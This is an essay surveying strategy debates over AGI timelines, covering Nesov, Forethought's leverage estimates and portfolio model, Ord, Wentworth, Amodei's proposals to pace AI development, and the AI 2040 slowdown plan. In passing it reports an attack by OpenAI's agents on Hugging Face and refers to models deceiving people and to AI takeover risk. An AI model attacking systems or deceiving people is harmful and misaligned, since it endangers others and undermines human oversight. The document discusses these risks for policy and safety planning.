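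Early AI systems may also transform society well before AGI arrives. A plan that assumes today's governments and politics could then fail even if it is right about how AGI would work.

### Unfinished research as a guide for AI

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that research people have no hope of finishing in time is still valuable, because AIs could later continue it. Even a very incomplete theory helps people describe what they want an AI to investigate, so they rely less on its judgement about what matters. He thinks this applies particularly to decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals. The argument is less important for research on AI control, which developers may be able to use soon.

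One objection is that AI could redo the early work quickly. If a person spends five years on a theory and AI later works a hundred times as fast, the AI could repeat that work in 18 days, so the early work saves very little time. This is the calendar case again, because this kind of theory doesn't make AI a faster researcher.

But Nesov's argument is mainly about which research the AI does. Suppose the unfinished theory raises the chance that the AI pursues a line of work from 10% to 15%. If that work would make AGI safer, the increase could be worth far more than 18 days. If the AI would have pursued it anyway, the theory's only benefit is the 18 days. So early human work is most useful on questions that an AI might overlook or judge badly.

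The same point limits how ambitious the unfinished work can be. A commenter on Nesov's post asked about creating a digital copy of a brain without scanning it. If only a superintelligent system could complete that project, the human contribution might be negligible.

Another commenter guessed that theory is probably ten times less useful when AGI is near, mainly because it takes time away from work on present systems or policy. The commenter's worry about bad directions is more serious. Handing a mistaken theory to AI could entrench the mistake, and thousands of agents could build on it before anyone noticed.

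AI researchers also have to be allowed to continue the work. One reply to Nesov argued that they will probably ignore a line of research that AI companies' leaders don't respect, so its supporters should focus on making it credible. Others answered that outsiders can already use leading models for their own projects, and can continue to as long as one company keeps selling access. But companies control most of the computing power and might keep their best research systems for themselves. If progress were fast enough, public models that lagged by only 90 days could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

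David Africa expects human judgement to become more valuable as AI makes research projects easier to carry out. He thinks AI can suggest ways to express a safety concern mathematically, but that people still have to judge whether the result captures the concern. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. He recommends that funders stop paying for extra capacity to carry out projects and instead invest in researchers who are good at choosing them. This fits Nesov's argument, but 18 months is a short time to train such researchers, so the recommendation mainly helps those who already have the skill.

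Some early work keeps its value even if AI has excellent judgement, because the work takes calendar time. A comment on Nesov's post gives the example of ageing research, which requires following people for many years. More AI researchers can analyse the records faster, but they can't collect decades of observations in a month. By contrast, another commenter suggested delaying projects that are mostly engineering until AI has made engineering easy.

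## How strategists divide effort between near and distant AGI

People who don't know whether AGI is two years away or twenty often plan for the near case when deciding what to work on. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on its dangers by then, and the risk that AI takes control away from people is probably higher, so each person's work should count for more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts both points but gives several reasons on the other side.

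### Leverage

Forethought uses "leverage" for the impact one can expect from a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right. How likely that timeline is remains a separate matter, and a planner needs both numbers. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It also separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

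trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding one

Preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a few people then use obedient AI to seize control of the world. Work on preventing takeover is therefore worth more in scenarios where everything else is likely to go well.

Several considerations favour focusing on distant scenarios. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by about 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. Researchers would also understand the problem better, since some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, have had thorough public analysis only in the last few years. And AI would probably improve more slowly after research is automated, which would give institutions more warning and funders more time to hire AI workers that people can still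 control.

Late AGI suggests slower improvement afterward only if technological distance is the reason for the delay. If each advance in AI is difficult and expensive, automation comes later and the progress that follows is slower too. But a war that cut off the supply of chips might delay AGI for years while researchers kept improving algorithms, and progress could be very fast once chips were available again.

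Distant scenarios have drawbacks as well. Governments and other philanthropists will probably spend more on takeover risk by then, which leaves less for anyone else to do. Safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. A longer wait also leaves more time for an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. Near AGI also has one advantage for safety. Developers would probably train it on human writing first, as they do now, so it might learn human values more easily than a system trained only to win games.

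Two Forethought researchers tried to quantify the value of a future without a takeover. Both estimated the chance of getting past each of four further dangers: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures of moral reflection or compromise. Multiplying the four chances gives a rough value for each scenario.

| Full automation of AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
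|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| End of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| End of 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

The first researcher's figure for 2045 is 0.14 in the note, but the four probabilities behind it multiply to 0.16. The first researcher is about four times as optimistic as the second, mainly because they disagree about how likely people with good enough values are to have power. This difference in optimism doesn't affect the choice between scenarios, which depends only on the ratios within each column. Averting a takeover is worth about 30% more in 2035 than in 2027 by the first researcher's estimates, and 54% more by the second's. So a person who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

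Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. Forethought therefore suggests that work to prevent takeover focus on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work aimed at the short end and funding at the long end. It suggests that work on other aspects of the future focus on timelines of more than ten years, mainly because takeover is more likely to be avoided on those timelines. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are better suited to near AGI, while recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political office and building up safety research in China are better suited to distant AGI.

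All of these numbers are guesses. The two researchers initially thought the future would be most valuable if AGI came late, but the exercise left them unsure, and they say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day. The strongest influence on the 2045 figures was the greater chance that China would lead, which they hadn't fully appreciated beforehand.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

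Toby Ord recommends against choosing a scenario. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed experts disagree so much about dates that nobody should be confident in a narrow range. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AGI early, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work by then.

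Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for AI that arrives soon, because that is when they will be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on this scenario and neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or completing a doctorate. He thinks that, as a group, they should take on some of these projects, even if most individuals work on something quicker.

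Ord once thought he had no time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later. That figure is slightly too high, because a book that starts to have an effect a few months before AI arrives can't change much. For a project that takes ten years, Ord's distribution puts the chance of being too late at roughly 2 in 5. He also acknowledges that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for both lateness and neglectedness.

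The world will also have changed by the time distant AGI arrives. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Ord concludes that people planning for this case should rely less on the details of current politics. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI arrived late.

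### Do researchers need to know the date?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that the time left before AGI mostly didn't matter for strategy in his field. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best existing alignment idea would take about 18 months. He argued that anyone with more time than that should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred. For recruitment, he thought timelines mattered only if AGI was less than about five years away, because a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

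*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* accepts most of these premises but rejects the conclusion. One difficulty is that "long-term" covers very different projects. A theory that needs thirty years and an experiment that needs three are both long-term by an 18-month standard, but only the experiment will be finished if AGI is ten years away. Nesov's argument that AI could continue unfinished research only partly solves this problem.

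The date also provides some evidence about how technically similar AGI will be to current systems. Wentworth agreed that it matters which design reaches AGI first, but he considered this a separate question from when AGI arrives, and a more useful one for forecasters to study. He has a point, since a researcher studying the inner workings of transformers needs to know whether AGI will be one, and the year is only an indirect clue.

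Wentworth made an exception to his claim, because he thought timelines do matter if there is a real chance of AGI within 18 months. This exception is more important now than in 2022, when most forecasters were very confident that there was no such chance. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". By Wentworth's reasoning, anyone who gives that forecast even modest weight should spend some effort getting present methods ready for use.

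A later post, *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that people who change their strategy with every new model probably chose a fragile strategy to begin with. That is sensible advice for individuals, who lose time whenever they switch, but a funder with many projects can move some of its money without abandoning any of them.

### An illustrative portfolio

Probability and leverage can be combined in a simple model. The numbers here are invented. Suppose near, middle and distant AGI have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and leverage of 2, 3 and 1. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the effort spent on a scenario adds the same benefit. If *p* is a scenario's probability, *L* its leverage and *e* its share of the effort, the expected benefit is:

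Σ *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ* × log(*eᵢ*)

A little more effort on a scenario adds benefit at the rate *pL* / *e*. In the best division, this rate is the same for all three scenarios, since otherwise moving effort from one to another would increase the total benefit. Each scenario's share of effort is therefore proportional to *pL*. The products are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, so the shares are about 29%, 57% and 14%.

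| Leverage figures | Near | Middle | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Near leverage rises from 2 to 4 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Middle leverage falls from 3 to 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Distant leverage rises from 1 to 3 | 22% | 44% | 33% |

Every scenario still gets some of the budget even if one figure changes a lot. Without diminishing returns, the whole budget would go to the scenario with the largest product. That is the middle scenario until leverage in the near scenario passes 4, when the whole budget would switch to the near one. Uncertainty about the date therefore isn't enough to justify a portfolio. The first efforts in each scenario must also be worth more than later ones, which is likely in a field with many neglected problems.

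These shares describe everyone's effort combined, and a single funder may need to divide its own effort very differently. Suppose other people already spend 54 units on near AGI, 27 on middle and 9 on distant, and a funder has 10 to add. Near AGI already has more than its share of the total, so the funder should give about 9.8 units to the middle scenario, 0.2 to the distant one and nothing to the near one. Ord's suspicion that specialists already bet heavily on early AGI therefore matters a lot, though he says he can't be sure because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

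Most real projects also help in more than one scenario. Researchers who come together to prepare for AGI in 2027 can work on other problems if it doesn't arrive.

### Slowing development and steering it

Strategists who divide their effort as a portfolio treat the probabilities of early and late AGI as fixed, but governments and companies could change them by slowing development. A slowdown gives people more time for protective work without reducing the research still needed to reach AGI. Slowing all research equally doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive, but a slowdown that exempts safety research can change it, as steering does. For example, if a dangerous capability is ten years away and its safeguard is twelve, slowing only the capability research by a little more than a sixth would make the safeguard arrive first.

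In a steadily growing field, a one-off push gains less time when more work remains, but a lasting slowdown gains more. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If governments froze the size of training runs, only the algorithms would improve. AGI that was five years away would then take 12 years, and AGI that was 20 years away would take 47, provided the freeze held for all of that time. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, but progress might be slower without larger experiments, or faster if companies moved their staff to algorithms.

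### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. His two main concerns were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination.

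Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models fail in ways that researchers can learn from. The argument is less convincing for laws and international agreements, which governments could have started preparing in 2023.

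His follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers could use the new model immediately. The measure therefore steers research a little as well as slowing it. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

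Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain. The estimates are very uncertain, but all are well under a year.

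Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would verify each other's slowdown, and several companies would develop AI gradually and publish everything except the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Plan A combines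 this slowdown with steering research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a treaty that slows the race while research on aligning and controlling AI continues.

Much of the argument about Plan A concerns algorithms. One critic thinks that limits on large data centres won't be enough, because researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic would make it a crime to share important discoveries. Defenders point out that Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing power, in which case controlling chips would slow algorithmic progress too. A secret method would also be dangerous, because the American and Chinese governments could each use it without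 the other knowing.

If the treaty collapsed, the race would resume, and the delay would have helped only if alignment had advanced faster than capabilities in the meantime. A pause that stopped both kinds of research for ten years would leave the same work to do and no more time to do it. It could leave less time if companies had accumulated more chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something similar with firmer limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computation used in training, tracks AI chips and restricts dangerous research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

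Forethought's estimates give a different reason for caution about long delays. On the first researcher's figures, a future without takeover is worth about a quarter less if research is automated in 2045 than if it is automated in 2027. To make up for that, the delay would have to raise the chance of avoiding takeover by about a third, for example from 60% to 80%. On the second researcher's figures, almost any increase in that chance would be enough. But much of the loss comes from the growing influence of authoritarian governments, and a treaty that divided power in advance might prevent some of it.

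### Who would slow down

A country or company that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over the next competitor. If it is six months ahead and waits a year, the competitor reaches AGI first, perhaps with less care. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If that failed, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing.

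Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei rejecting a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Those restrictions would lengthen the American lead and make it safer to slow down alone, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

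President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Democratic-majority Congress may be more willing to pass a law, but Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

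In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. Limits that companies agree among themselves could protect the leaders' position whether or not they made AI safer. Outside evaluators answer part of this objection, and six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. But evaluators can only check whether a company keeps to its limits, and someone else has to decide what those limits should be.

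*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but warns against assuming that political will can't change. Leading AI research needs many chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control if they decided to act. Ways to track those chips and verify a treaty would take time to develop, so that work has to begin before governments are ready to agree.
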